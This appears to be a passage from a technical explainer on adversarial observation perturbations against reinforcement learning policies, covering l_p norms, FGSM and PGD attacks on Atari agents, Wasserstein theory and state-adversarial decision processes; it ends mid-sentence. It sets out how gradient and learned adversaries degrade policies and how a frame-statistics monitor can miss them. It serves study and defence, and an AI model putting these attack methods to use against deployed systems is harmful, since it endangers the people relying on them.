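# Worst-case l_p-norm bounded distributional shift and the input vulnerability of reinforcement learning policies

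## Background: policies, norms and small changes to an input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting in an environment. After each action, the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes those probabilities, often directly from the pixels of a camera or a video game.

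A policy of this kind that wins a game may start to lose it when a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, is added to each observation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attacks on such systems: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the policy itself. The failure described here involves changes only to the observations, the numbers that reach the network. Training is over, and the game runs as before. Researchers took most of their tools for studying this failure from earlier work on image classifiers.

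### A game as a decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states S; a set of actions A; a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function r(s, a); and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

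The Atari game Pong, a simple version of table tennis, fits this model if the state includes several consecutive frames. The player moves a paddle up or down or leaves it where it is, gains 1 for each point won and loses 1 for each point conceded, and the game ends when either side has 21 points. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is going, so two different situations can produce the same picture. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) therefore gave their network the last four frames together, each in greyscale and 84 by 84 pixels, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). In Atari research, "state" usually means this stack of 28,224 numbers. The emulator's internal memory, which holds the ball's actual position, is separate, so an adversary who alters the stack does not change it.

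The return is the sum of rewards over an episode (here, one game), with later rewards discounted by γ per step:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. Training maximises the discounted sum of rewards, but papers normally report Atari scores as undiscounted totals. In Pong, Mnih and colleagues reported an average score of 20 for their DQN, −3 for an expert human player and −20.4 for random play, so an attack can lower a good policy's score by up to about 40 points.

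Two functions describe how good a situation is under a policy π. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onward. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. For the best possible policy the Q-function, written Q*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A DQN outputs an estimated value for each action, and training pushes these estimates towards satisfying the equation. During play, the agent takes the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value in the observed state.

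That choice depends only on the order of the outputs. While the ball is still far from the paddle, "up" and "down" may differ very little in value because there is time to correct a mistake, so a small change in the outputs can reverse their order. An action flip is a change in the greedy action caused by a perturbation, and it may lose the point or have no effect on the score.

### Norms and balls

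Call the perturbation η: the list of d differences between the altered input and the original. A norm turns that list into one number. The l_1 norm adds up the absolute values. The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The l_∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list. All three belong to one family,

‖η‖_p = (|η₁|^p + … + |η_d|^p)^(1/p),

with l_∞ as the limit when p grows without bound. They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the smaller. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare two ways of altering a single frame of 84 by 84, or 7,056, pixels:

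| Change to one frame | l_∞ | l_2 | l_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 1/255 | 0.0039 | 0.33 | 27.7 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row is simple arithmetic: 1/255, then √7,056/255 = 84/255, then 7,056/255. By the l_∞ norm the faint overall shift is 255 times smaller than the single white dot, and by the l_1 norm it is almost 28 times larger. A bare statement such as "ε = 0.3" therefore means little until one knows the norm, the pixel scale and the number of inputs. (If all four stacked frames shift by 1/255, the l_∞ figure stays put while the l_2 figure doubles to 0.66 and the l_1 figure quadruples to 110.7.)

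The perturbation ball B(s) is the set of all observations within distance ε of the true state s in the chosen norm:

B(s) = { s′ : ‖s′ − s‖_p ≤ ε }

The radius ε, also called the perturbation budget, is the largest change allowed to one observation. The l_∞ ball is a box, so each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. In l_1, the absolute changes to all the pixels must sum to at most ε, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest stay the same. Reinforcement learning papers also use ε for the rate of random exploratory actions, an unrelated quantity.

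On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the figure 1/255 is the step between adjacent levels in an 8-bit image, which stores 256 levels and discards anything finer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when every pixel differs by less than the precision of the sensor or the file. That gives a radius at which a changed answer is plainly an error, even without human viewers to judge it.

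### Small changes that fool image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first demonstration in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in l_2, that makes a classifier assign it a chosen wrong label while every pixel stays within its legal range. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser that balances the size of the change against the classifier's loss (the error score that training reduces). The method worked on every sample they tried, across several kinds of network.

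Random noise is much less effective than targeted changes. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable but left accuracy at 51%, while targeted changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced it to zero. Targeted changes built for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a separate 100-unit network on 20.3% of images, while somewhat stronger Gaussian noise fooled it on none. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) sets up the same kind of search for policies, looking for a change that flips the action instead of one that produces a wrong label. The smallest change that flips the action is a minimal perturbation.

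Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a formula. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on input x with correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel rises. If the loss were exactly linear near x, the most damaging change inside an l_∞ ball would move every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

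This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one backward pass through the network. With ε = 0.25, the altered digits were still legible, but a network that normally made few mistakes misclassified 89.4% of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the success of the gradient-sign step to the number of inputs. Take a linear function with 7,056 weights of average size m. A gradient-sign step of 1/255 changes its output by 27.7m, because the change to every pixel moves the output in the same direction. Random shifts of 1/255 up or down mostly cancel, and if the weights are of similar size, the typical change is 0.33m, which is 84 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are linear enough to have the same weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this explanation. A ReLU-style network is made of linear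 pieces, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. This casts some doubt on the explanation, but the attack still works because it needs only a direction in which the loss increases.

For the other two norms, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) matches the budgets to a uniform shift of ε, which gives ε√d in l_2 and εd in l_1. The l_2 step follows the gradient, rescaled to the permitted length. The l_1 step uses the whole budget on the pixels with the steepest gradients and pushes each to its limit. In Korkmaz's notation, the one-step attack is the gradient divided by its l_p norm. This is the right step for p = 2, but for p = ∞ it is weaker than the sign step, because only the pixel with the steepest gradient moves by the full ε.

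A linear approximation gets worse with distance, and the obvious remedy is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. For an l_∞ ball, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The repeated attack is usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), although its steps are meant to increase the loss. On ImageNet photographs, with steps of one grey level out of 255, it was a stronger attack than the single step for radii up to about 48 grey levels.

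Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one objective:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in 𝒮 of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The expectation is over images and their labels, and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, which in their experiments is an l_∞ ball around zero. The attacker tackles the inner maximum, and the trainer tackles the outer minimum. Adversarial training does the trainer's part by running PGD on each training image and then taking an ordinary learning step on the altered image. Vanilla training omits the attack. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their 2017 tests.

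If the loss stays small at the true inner maximum, no perturbation in 𝒮 can fool the network. But PGD finds only a high point of the loss, which is a lower bound on the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images and found similar final losses. This suggests that gradient attacks are unlikely to find much higher losses, though Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. A good score against PGD is therefore evidence of robustness but not proof. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues cites work in which networks with state-of-the-art defences are still vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

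### The first attacks on policies

Early in 2017 two groups independently applied the gradient-sign attack to policies. The attack needs a label, and while an image has a correct class, nobody supplies the correct action for a frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues assumed that a trained policy plays well, so they used its preferred action as the label and raised the loss against that. A DQN's choice of the greedy action has zero gradient almost everywhere, so for the attack they turned its Q-values into probabilities. Across four Atari games and three training algorithms, an l_∞ radius of 0.001 in many cases cut the score by half or more. That radius is about a quarter of one grey level, so rounding the frame to 8 bits would erase the change, and it has to be added after any such rounding. With matched budgets the l_1 attack did the most damage, and in one Pong frame it added a fake ball below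 the real one. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, found that random noise of up to 0.02 barely hurt their Pong policy, while gradient-sign changes succeeded at much lower levels. They also found that timing matters, since about 120 perturbations per game, placed where the policy's value estimate was high, did far more harm than about 125 placed at every tenth frame. Credit for the idea is less clear, since *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017) traces it to work by Behzadan and Munir from the same year. Huang's group and Kos and Song both computed each perturbation from the current input, and a formal model of an adversary that alters observations throughout an episode came only later.

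## What "worst-case l_p-norm bounded distributional shift" means

Researchers use several terms to describe how policies fail under tiny changes to their observations. The longest, "worst-case l_p-norm bounded distributional shift", comes from Ezgi Korkmaz's 2021 paper on Atari policies. Korkmaz asks whether adversarial training moves a policy's sensitivity to this shift towards different directions in the input. Korkmaz doesn't define the phrase, but later restates the question with "perturbations" in place of "distributional shift", and the experiments compute minimal perturbations that stay below 1/255 in l_∞. The two terms are evidently synonyms in the paper.

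*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) uses the shorter phrase "worst-case distributional shift". The word "worst-case" matters because a later Korkmaz paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies "imperceptible distributional shift" to blurring, rotation and changes of brightness, which are not computed from the network under test.

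The standard name is "adversarial perturbations on state observations", as in the title of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Most other papers do not mention distributions. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) and *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), which also uses "state perturbation attack", define the same l_p ball around the true state. A literature search will find far more under these names than under Korkmaz's.

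### From a map to a shifted distribution

In machine learning, "distributional shift" usually means that a system meets different data in use from the data it trained on. In reinforcement learning the term is looser. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found authors using it for mismatches between trajectories, between visited states, and between stored and live data. They propose to start from a single step of interaction, with true state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r:

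p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Under their definition, a distributional shift is a change in this joint distribution, which requires a change in at least one of the mechanisms that generate its factors. An adversary ν changes the second factor, so the observation is ν(s) instead of the true state s.

Write d for the occupancy distribution, which records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each true state. The observed states then follow a different distribution, written ν_#d. It gives a set A of observations the probability that d gives to all the true states that ν sends into A:

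(ν_#d)(A) = d({ s : ν(s) ∈ A })

This is the literal sense in which a perturbation shifts a distribution. The condition ‖ν(s) − s‖_p ≤ ε says that no probability travels farther than ε. (The attack also changes d itself, because different actions lead to different true states.)

An attack can leave the distribution of observations unchanged. If a policy visits two neighbouring states equally often and ν swaps them, the observations have the same distribution as before, but the policy may now choose the wrong action every time. Wibowo and colleagues give a similar example with a mirrored camera, where the change appears only in the joint distribution of states and observations. A monitor that checks the overall statistics of incoming frames could therefore miss a damaging ν.

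None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their mapping tests a change in the observation mechanism. A claim of robustness to "distributional shift" in this literature may not involve perturbation balls at all.

### The Wasserstein equivalence

The distributional reading has a precise counterpart in optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another by moving mass. Two distributions μ and μ′ are within ε of each other in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, written W_∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε, if μ can be turned into μ′ by moving essentially no mass farther than ε. An adversary confined to the ball always produces a distribution within this distance of the original, since ν is itself such a way of moving the mass.

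One might expect the set of all distributions within ε to give an attacker more room than point-by-point changes. For the worst expected loss it gives none. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that

sup over μ′ with W_∞(μ, μ′) ≤ ε of E_{x∼μ′}[φ(x)] = E_{x∼μ}[ sup over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of φ(x′) ]

In this formula, φ is a non-negative loss, d(x, x′) is the distance between two inputs, and "sup" is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum whenever there is one. The left side is the worst case over shifted distributions. The right side is the average, over inputs, of the worst-case loss within each input's ball.

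The conditions are mild. The loss must be upper semi-analytic, which every Borel-measurable function is, so any loss a practitioner is likely to use qualifies. The worst case over maps that send each input to one point in its ball also has the same value if the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning roughly that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. For two-class problems with a loss of 0 or 1, Pydi and Jog don't need upper semi-continuity. Their result holds for any Borel decision region, and some map attains the worst case.

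To illustrate the theorem, consider a classifier that reads one number and answers "high" whenever it is 0.5 or more, although the correct answer is always "low". The inputs are 0.2 with probability 50%, 0.45 with probability 30% and 0.9 with probability 20%, so the error rate is 20%. With ε = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.45 to 0.5 and the error rate rises to 50%. The adversary can't move 0.2 as far as 0.5, so no distribution within 0.1 of the original in W_∞ has a higher error rate.

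The more common 1-Wasserstein distance limits the average movement instead of the largest. An average of 0.1 is enough to move all the mass at 0.45 and also 28% of the total from 0.2 to 0.5, which raises the error rate to 78%. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives the general result that the worst case over a W_∞ ball never exceeds the worst case over a ball of the same radius in a Wasserstein distance of finite order. Robustness inside an l_p ball is therefore the weaker property.

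It still gives some protection against a shift with a small average. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives the bound

Risk′ ≤ Risk_R + μ/R

Risk′ is the failure probability under the new distribution, Risk_R is the worst-case failure probability inside balls of radius R, and μ now stands for a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The bound holds because, if the average movement is at most μ, at most μ/R of the mass moves farther than R, and the rest stays within the balls that Risk_R accounts for. This is true for any R, so one can choose the value that gives the tightest bound. In the example, a shift with an average movement of 0.01 can raise the error rate to at most 40%, and setting R just under 0.05 gives a bound just above 40%.

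The right side of Pydi and Jog's formula is also the inner part of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training objective. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states that training against the worst point in each ball is the same as training against the worst distribution in a W_∞ ball.

Pydi and Jog's result is for classifiers with a finite set of labels and a fixed data distribution, so it carries over to policies only in part. It covers the rate of action flips if we fix a collection of true states and label each with its greedy action, as Huang's group did for their attacks. It does not cover the return, because the adversary's changes affect which states come next.

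A version that works one state at a time is easier to obtain. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) lets the adversary draw the observed state at random from B(s). The adversary may use exactly the distributions within W_∞ distance ε of a point mass at s. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is deterministic, so randomising inside the ball cannot lower the return further than a deterministic map ν can.

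### What "worst-case" adds

A worst-case shift is defined only for a particular policy. Zhang and colleagues write the strongest adversary as ν*(π) because a different policy π generally has a different ν*. By contrast, an ordinary change of test data is the same for every model, as when someone photographs the same objects in winter and tests each classifier on those photographs.

Korkmaz's 2023 paper formalizes the distinction with two definitions. A high-sensitivity direction is a function ξ(s, π) that changes each state, keeps the result within a set perceptual distance of the original, and lowers the expected return below a fraction δ of its normal value. It takes the policy π as input, so it can exploit everything about how that policy behaves. In the restricted definition, the function ξ(s) has no access to the policy, and the same changes must lower the expected return below that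 fraction for every policy in a given set. Adversarial perturbations fall under the first definition. Both definitions limit the change by perceptual distance, while the l_p ball limits it by a norm.

The worst-case shift depends on the policy, so two policies evaluated "at ε = 1/255" have the same perturbation budget but generally receive different observations. *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) shows that the adversarial risk of a given function equals its ordinary risk on a shifted distribution that depends on the function. If someone records the perturbations computed against one policy and replays them to another, the second policy faces an ordinary shift, and its score may be a poor guide to its own worst case.

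If a policy has an expected return of at least 15 under ν*(π), no fixed sensor fault, random or systematic, can push that return below 15 as long as every reading stays inside the ball.

The meaning of "worst" also depends on the objective. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean the lowest return, while in Korkmaz's 2021 experiments it means an action flip, regardless of the effect on the return.

### Brightness, noise and hidden information

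Several familiar problems change p(o | s), the same factor the adversary changes. They differ in how large the change is and whether it depends on the policy.

A change of brightness and contrast is among the simplest shifts. Korkmaz (2023) replaces each pixel value s(i, j) with α · s(i, j) + β, using α = 1.7 and β = 40 for Pong. On a scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 100 moves to 210. That is a change of 110 grey levels, and an l_∞ ball of radius 1/255 allows only one, so the ball excludes this shift. Applying the formula requires no access to the network. Korkmaz chose α and β separately for each game, which leaves some room to pick damaging values, but far less than computing a new change for every frame would.

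Random sensor noise can be as small as an adversarial perturbation. A car's GPS reading drifts by a few metres while the car stays where it is, and the drift has no connection with how the car's policy would react. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, the two kinds of change act on the same policies at the same l_∞ radius. The policies control simulated robots and had vanilla training. The scores are averages over 50 episodes:

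| Robot | Radius ε | No perturbation | Uniform random noise | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 2101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 3007 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 5261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 5486 | −660 |

Noise lowered Ant's score by about 7%, while the adversary made the robot run the wrong way, which turned its score negative. Noise affected Hopper and Walker2d more, lowering each score by about a third, with a wide spread between episodes. Because the adversary is itself trained, the scores under attack are only upper estimates of the true worst case.

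(Gaussian noise does not strictly fit inside any ball, because it has no largest value. A worst-case guarantee at radius ε covers it only for as long as every reading happens to stay within ε.)

Partial observability means that the observation leaves out something the agent needs, as a single frame of Pong leaves out the direction of the ball. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a fixed rule p(o | s) generates the observations. An agent can learn that rule and compensate for it, often by remembering what it saw earlier. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an adversary may report a neighbouring cell instead of the agent's true one. When the agent followed the policy that was optimal without interference, the adversary repeatedly steered it into traps. Once the adversary's rule was fixed, the problem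 became a POMDP, and a standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that collected almost the full reward. In the worst-case setting, the agent cannot compensate this way because the adversary chooses its rule after seeing the policy.

### Perturbed actions and uncertain transitions

Other work on robustness leaves the observations unchanged and perturbs, for example, the actions. The policy sees the true state and picks "up", but a faulty joystick sends "down". Zhang and colleagues cite 2019 research by Tessler and others on this case. A defence against perturbed observations may not protect against perturbed actions. If a policy takes the same action everywhere in B(s), an adversary ν cannot change the policy's choice in that state, but the joystick fault does as much harm as before.

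Robust Markov decision processes are the easiest to confuse with the worst-case ball, because they also involve an adversary and a worst case, and some papers call them simply "robust reinforcement learning". Their uncertainty lies in the transitions. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from a practical difficulty: optimal decisions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Iyengar (2005) models the doubt by attaching to each state and action a whole set 𝒫(s, a) of possible transition distributions. The agent then plans against the worst member of each set:

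V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of E_{s′∼p}[ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

A walking robot may have to cross a floor more slippery than the one it trained on. Its sensors report the position of every leg correctly and nothing alters the action it chooses, but its leg slides. In the observation setting, the floor is unchanged, but the robot receives the wrong position for its leg.

For a fixed policy the two settings look more alike than this suggests. An adversary who alters observations alters the actions, and so the robot moves from s to s′ with probability

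Σ over a of π(a | ν(s)) · p(s′ | s, a)

which is a changed transition probability. But the adversary can only reach mixtures of transitions that the robot's own actions would produce, weighted as the policy weights them somewhere in B(s). It cannot make the floor slippery. The range of possible changes also depends on the policy, whereas 𝒫(s, a) is the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

That difference determines how hard the planning problem is. The equation for V(s) holds when the worst case can vary independently from one state and action to the next, a condition called rectangularity. Under this condition, a robust Markov decision process has an optimal memoryless policy, and applying the equation repeatedly finds the optimal values. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that when an adversary perturbs the observations instead, some problems have no memoryless policy that is best in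 every state.

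## A decision process with an adversary between the state and the policy

The setting of that proof is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2020 as a list of six parts:

(S, A, B, r, p, γ)

Five of the six components make up an ordinary decision process. The sixth, B, gives the set B(s) of observations that an adversary may substitute for each true state s. In most applications B(s) is the l_p ball of radius ε, but the definition allows any set, and the proofs never use a norm. The adversary ν maps states to states, so every altered observation must also belong to the state space S. For Atari, S must therefore contain every pixel array in the ball, although the game never produces most of them. This does no harm, because only the policy receives the altered array.

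One step of play goes like this:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy draws an action a from π(· | ν(s)).
4. The environment pays r(s, a) and draws the next state s′ from p(· | s, a). Both depend on the true state s.

At the next step, the adversary perturbs the true state s′, so observation errors don't accumulate. An attack does lasting damage only through the actions it causes.

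Zhang and colleagues assume that ν is deterministic, depends only on the current true state and stays the same over time. Many attacks meet these conditions, including those of Huang's group and of Kos and Song. They left adversaries with memory to later work, but these conditions do not weaken the adversary against a policy without memory.

### The worst adversary for a fixed policy

Fix a policy π and an adversary ν. Together they behave like a single policy, π∘ν, which does in state s whatever π would do on observing ν(s). The usual Bellman equation applies to it:

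V^{π∘ν}(s) = Σ_a π(a | ν(s)) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V^{π∘ν}(s′) ]

The altered observation appears only inside π. For the value under the worst adversary, written Ṽ^π, the fixed ν(s) gives way to a minimum over everything in B(s):

Ṽ^π(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a | ŝ) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) Ṽ^π(s′) ]

The minimum includes future rewards, so the worst observation may leave the immediate reward unchanged but lead the agent to a state with low future rewards. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) criticised the gradient attacks of the time on this ground, because they rely on the unattacked policy or its Q-function and so in effect assume that the attack stops after the current step.

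Ṽ^π appears on both sides of the equation, so we can solve for it by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right side. This converges because the right side is a contraction. If two guesses differ by at most c in every state, then for any fixed observation ŝ the two right sides differ by at most γc, because the next-state values enter only as an average multiplied by γ. Taking the minimum over ŝ preserves this bound, because if every entry in one list is within γc of its counterpart in another, the smallest entries are also within γc of each other. Each sweep therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and the equation has exactly one solution. With γ = 0.99, it takes 459 sweeps to guarantee that the error has fallen to a hundredth of its initial size.

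Finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary Markov decision process. The true states are the same, and the adversary's "actions" in state s are the observations in B(s). The next state follows the same mixture of transitions as in the comparison with robust Markov decision processes, with ŝ in place of ν(s). The adversary's reward is the agent's expected reward with the sign reversed:

r̂(s, ŝ) = −Σ_a π(a | ŝ) r(s, a)

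To the adversary, the policy is part of the environment. Russo and Proutiere set the problem up this way in 2019 and restrict the adversary to observations within ε. Zhang and colleagues let it choose any state but penalize states outside B(s) so heavily that the best adversary never picks them.

By standard theory, a worst adversary exists when there are finitely many states. It needs neither randomness nor memory, so the assumption about ν is harmless here, and the same ν is worst from every starting state. An attacker can also search for ν by reinforcement learning without seeing inside the policy network.

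Exact sweeps are impractical when B(s) is large, because they try every observation in it. With a stack of four Atari frames, 8-bit pixels and an l_∞ radius of 1/255, each of the 28,224 pixel values can stay the same or change by one level in either direction. The ball therefore holds up to 3^28,224 observations, a number with more than 13,000 digits.

### Three states and two actions

Zhang and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. It has three states and two actions. Action A1 stays put, and A2 moves round a loop from S1 to S2 to S3 and back to S1. (The transition table printed in their appendix has misprints; these rules reproduce all the values stated there.)

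| True state | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, reward 0 | go to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | stay, reward 1 | go to S3, reward 0 |
| S3 | stay, reward 1 | go to S1, reward 0 |

The adversary may report any of the three states at any time, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Without an adversary, the best policy leaves S1 and then stays where it is. It earns a reward of 1 at every step, so its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state.

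This policy earns nothing under attack. When the agent is in S1, the adversary reports S2, so the agent stays in S1 for no reward. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary reports S1, so the agent moves on, again for no reward. Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the same attack works against all six because the adversary can always report a state that triggers the wrong action.

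A policy that ignores its observations gives the adversary nothing to work with. The two deterministic ones are "always A1" and "always A2". An agent can also toss a coin at every step, which is worth 50 from anywhere, with or without an adversary, because exactly one of the two actions pays in each state. (This is the extreme case of an inequality by which a policy whose action probabilities barely change inside B(s) can lose only a little return.)

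| Policy | Worst case from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A1 or A2 with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

From S1, the coin toss beats all eight deterministic policies, the best of which is worth 33.7. This cannot happen in an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. Randomness helps here because the agent must choose its policy before the adversary picks a report. An agent that is certain to stay is stuck in S1, while one that is certain to leave gives up the rewards of S2 and S3.

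The last row of the table, which is not in the paper but follows from the same equations, shows that an agent that stays 90% of the time does better from every start than one that stays half the time. It still leaves S1 after ten steps on average, and then spends longer in the states where staying is rewarded. No other policy without memory does noticeably better from S1. The adversary can keep reporting S1 against any such policy, which makes the agent play A1 with the same probability in every state, so it is enough to compare policies that ignore their observations. Among those, the value from S1 peaks at about 60.7, when the probability of A1 is close to 0.9.

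### Why no policy need be best in every state

In this environment, no memoryless policy, random or deterministic, is best from every state. "Always A1" is worth 100 from S2 and from S3, which is the maximum, so a policy that was best from every state would have to match it. In S2 the adversary can make any of the three reports, and taking A2 there even once loses a reward, so the policy would have to play A1 with certainty on every report. The only such policy is "always A1", which is worth 0 from S1, where a coin toss is worth 50.

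In an ordinary decision process, the agent can choose its action in S1 without affecting what it does in S2, so improving the value of one state never requires lowering the value of another. Under attack, the agent chooses a response to the report "S1", and the adversary decides in which true states that response is used. A response that raises the value of one state can therefore lower the value of another.

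*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for one given distribution of starting states, from a uniformly optimal policy, which is best for all such distributions. Zhang and colleagues showed that uniformly optimal policies do not always exist, but their result does not rule out an optimal policy for a given distribution.

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams of agents in which each agent has its own adversary. They show that a policy that is best in every state may not exist, and neither may the corresponding kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. They instead maximise the worst-case value averaged over the starting states, and prove that some policy attains this maximum when states and actions are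 finite. For a single agent without memory, this holds because the worst case is the minimum of finitely many continuous functions of the action probabilities, and such a minimum always reaches a highest value.

The best policy under this objective depends heavily on where games start. If the three-state game always starts in S1, the best policy is to stay about 90% of the time. If it starts in each state equally often, the best policy is "always A1", which averages 66.7 even though the agent earns nothing in a third of its games. Someone who cares about the worst start would reject that policy, and the formalism does not determine which criterion is right.

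### Policies with memory

The proof covers only policies that react to the current observation, and Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies as one way forward. Memory can help a great deal. If the agent knows that the game starts in S1, it can ignore the reports, play A2 once and A1 ever after, and collect the full 100, whereas the best policy without memory gets 60.7.

Memory helps much less if the agent doesn't know where it starts. Suppose the adversary reports S1 at every step and the agent does not see its rewards during play. Imagine three copies of the agent, one started in each state, all making the same moves. They always occupy three different states, so A1 rewards two of them and A2 rewards one. The three values therefore add up to at most 200. "Always A1" gets 0 from S1 and 100 from each of S2 and S3, so any policy that matches it from S2 and S3 can get at most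 0 from S1. So even with memory, no policy in this environment is best from every starting state.

A fixed adversary is much easier to handle. The one that defeated the ordinary policy reports S2 when the state is S1, and S1 when the state is S2 or S3. An agent that knows this rule plays A2 when it sees "S2" and A1 when it sees "S1", and gets 100 in every state again without any memory. But the new policy also uses both actions, so a new adversary can reduce it to 0 again. Training against one frozen attack has the same weakness.

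In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested memory on larger problems with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a running summary of past inputs. Each score below is the lowest average under six kinds of attack, for the median agent out of 21. The last two columns are for agents that trained alongside a learned adversary.

| Robot | Vanilla, no memory | Vanilla, LSTM | Adversary in training, no memory | Adversary in training, LSTM |
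|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | 1086 | 1259 | 2213 | 3219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | −886 | 2170 | 2485 |

Memory did little without adversarial training, and on HalfCheetah the score was lower with it. An agent trained without an adversary has no incentive to learn to cross-check its observations. Among agents trained with an adversary, the LSTM did better than the agent without memory on all four robots, though the gap of 315 on HalfCheetah is small compared with the standard deviations of 2,097 and 1,488 between episodes.

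A policy with memory also gives the adversary more to exploit, because the same observation can cause different actions depending on what came before. The worst adversary therefore has to take into account the policy's memory as well as the true state, and a ν that depends only on the current state may no longer be the worst one.

### Beliefs about the true state

An agent can also condense its history into a belief b, a probability for each possible true state. After action a and a new observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

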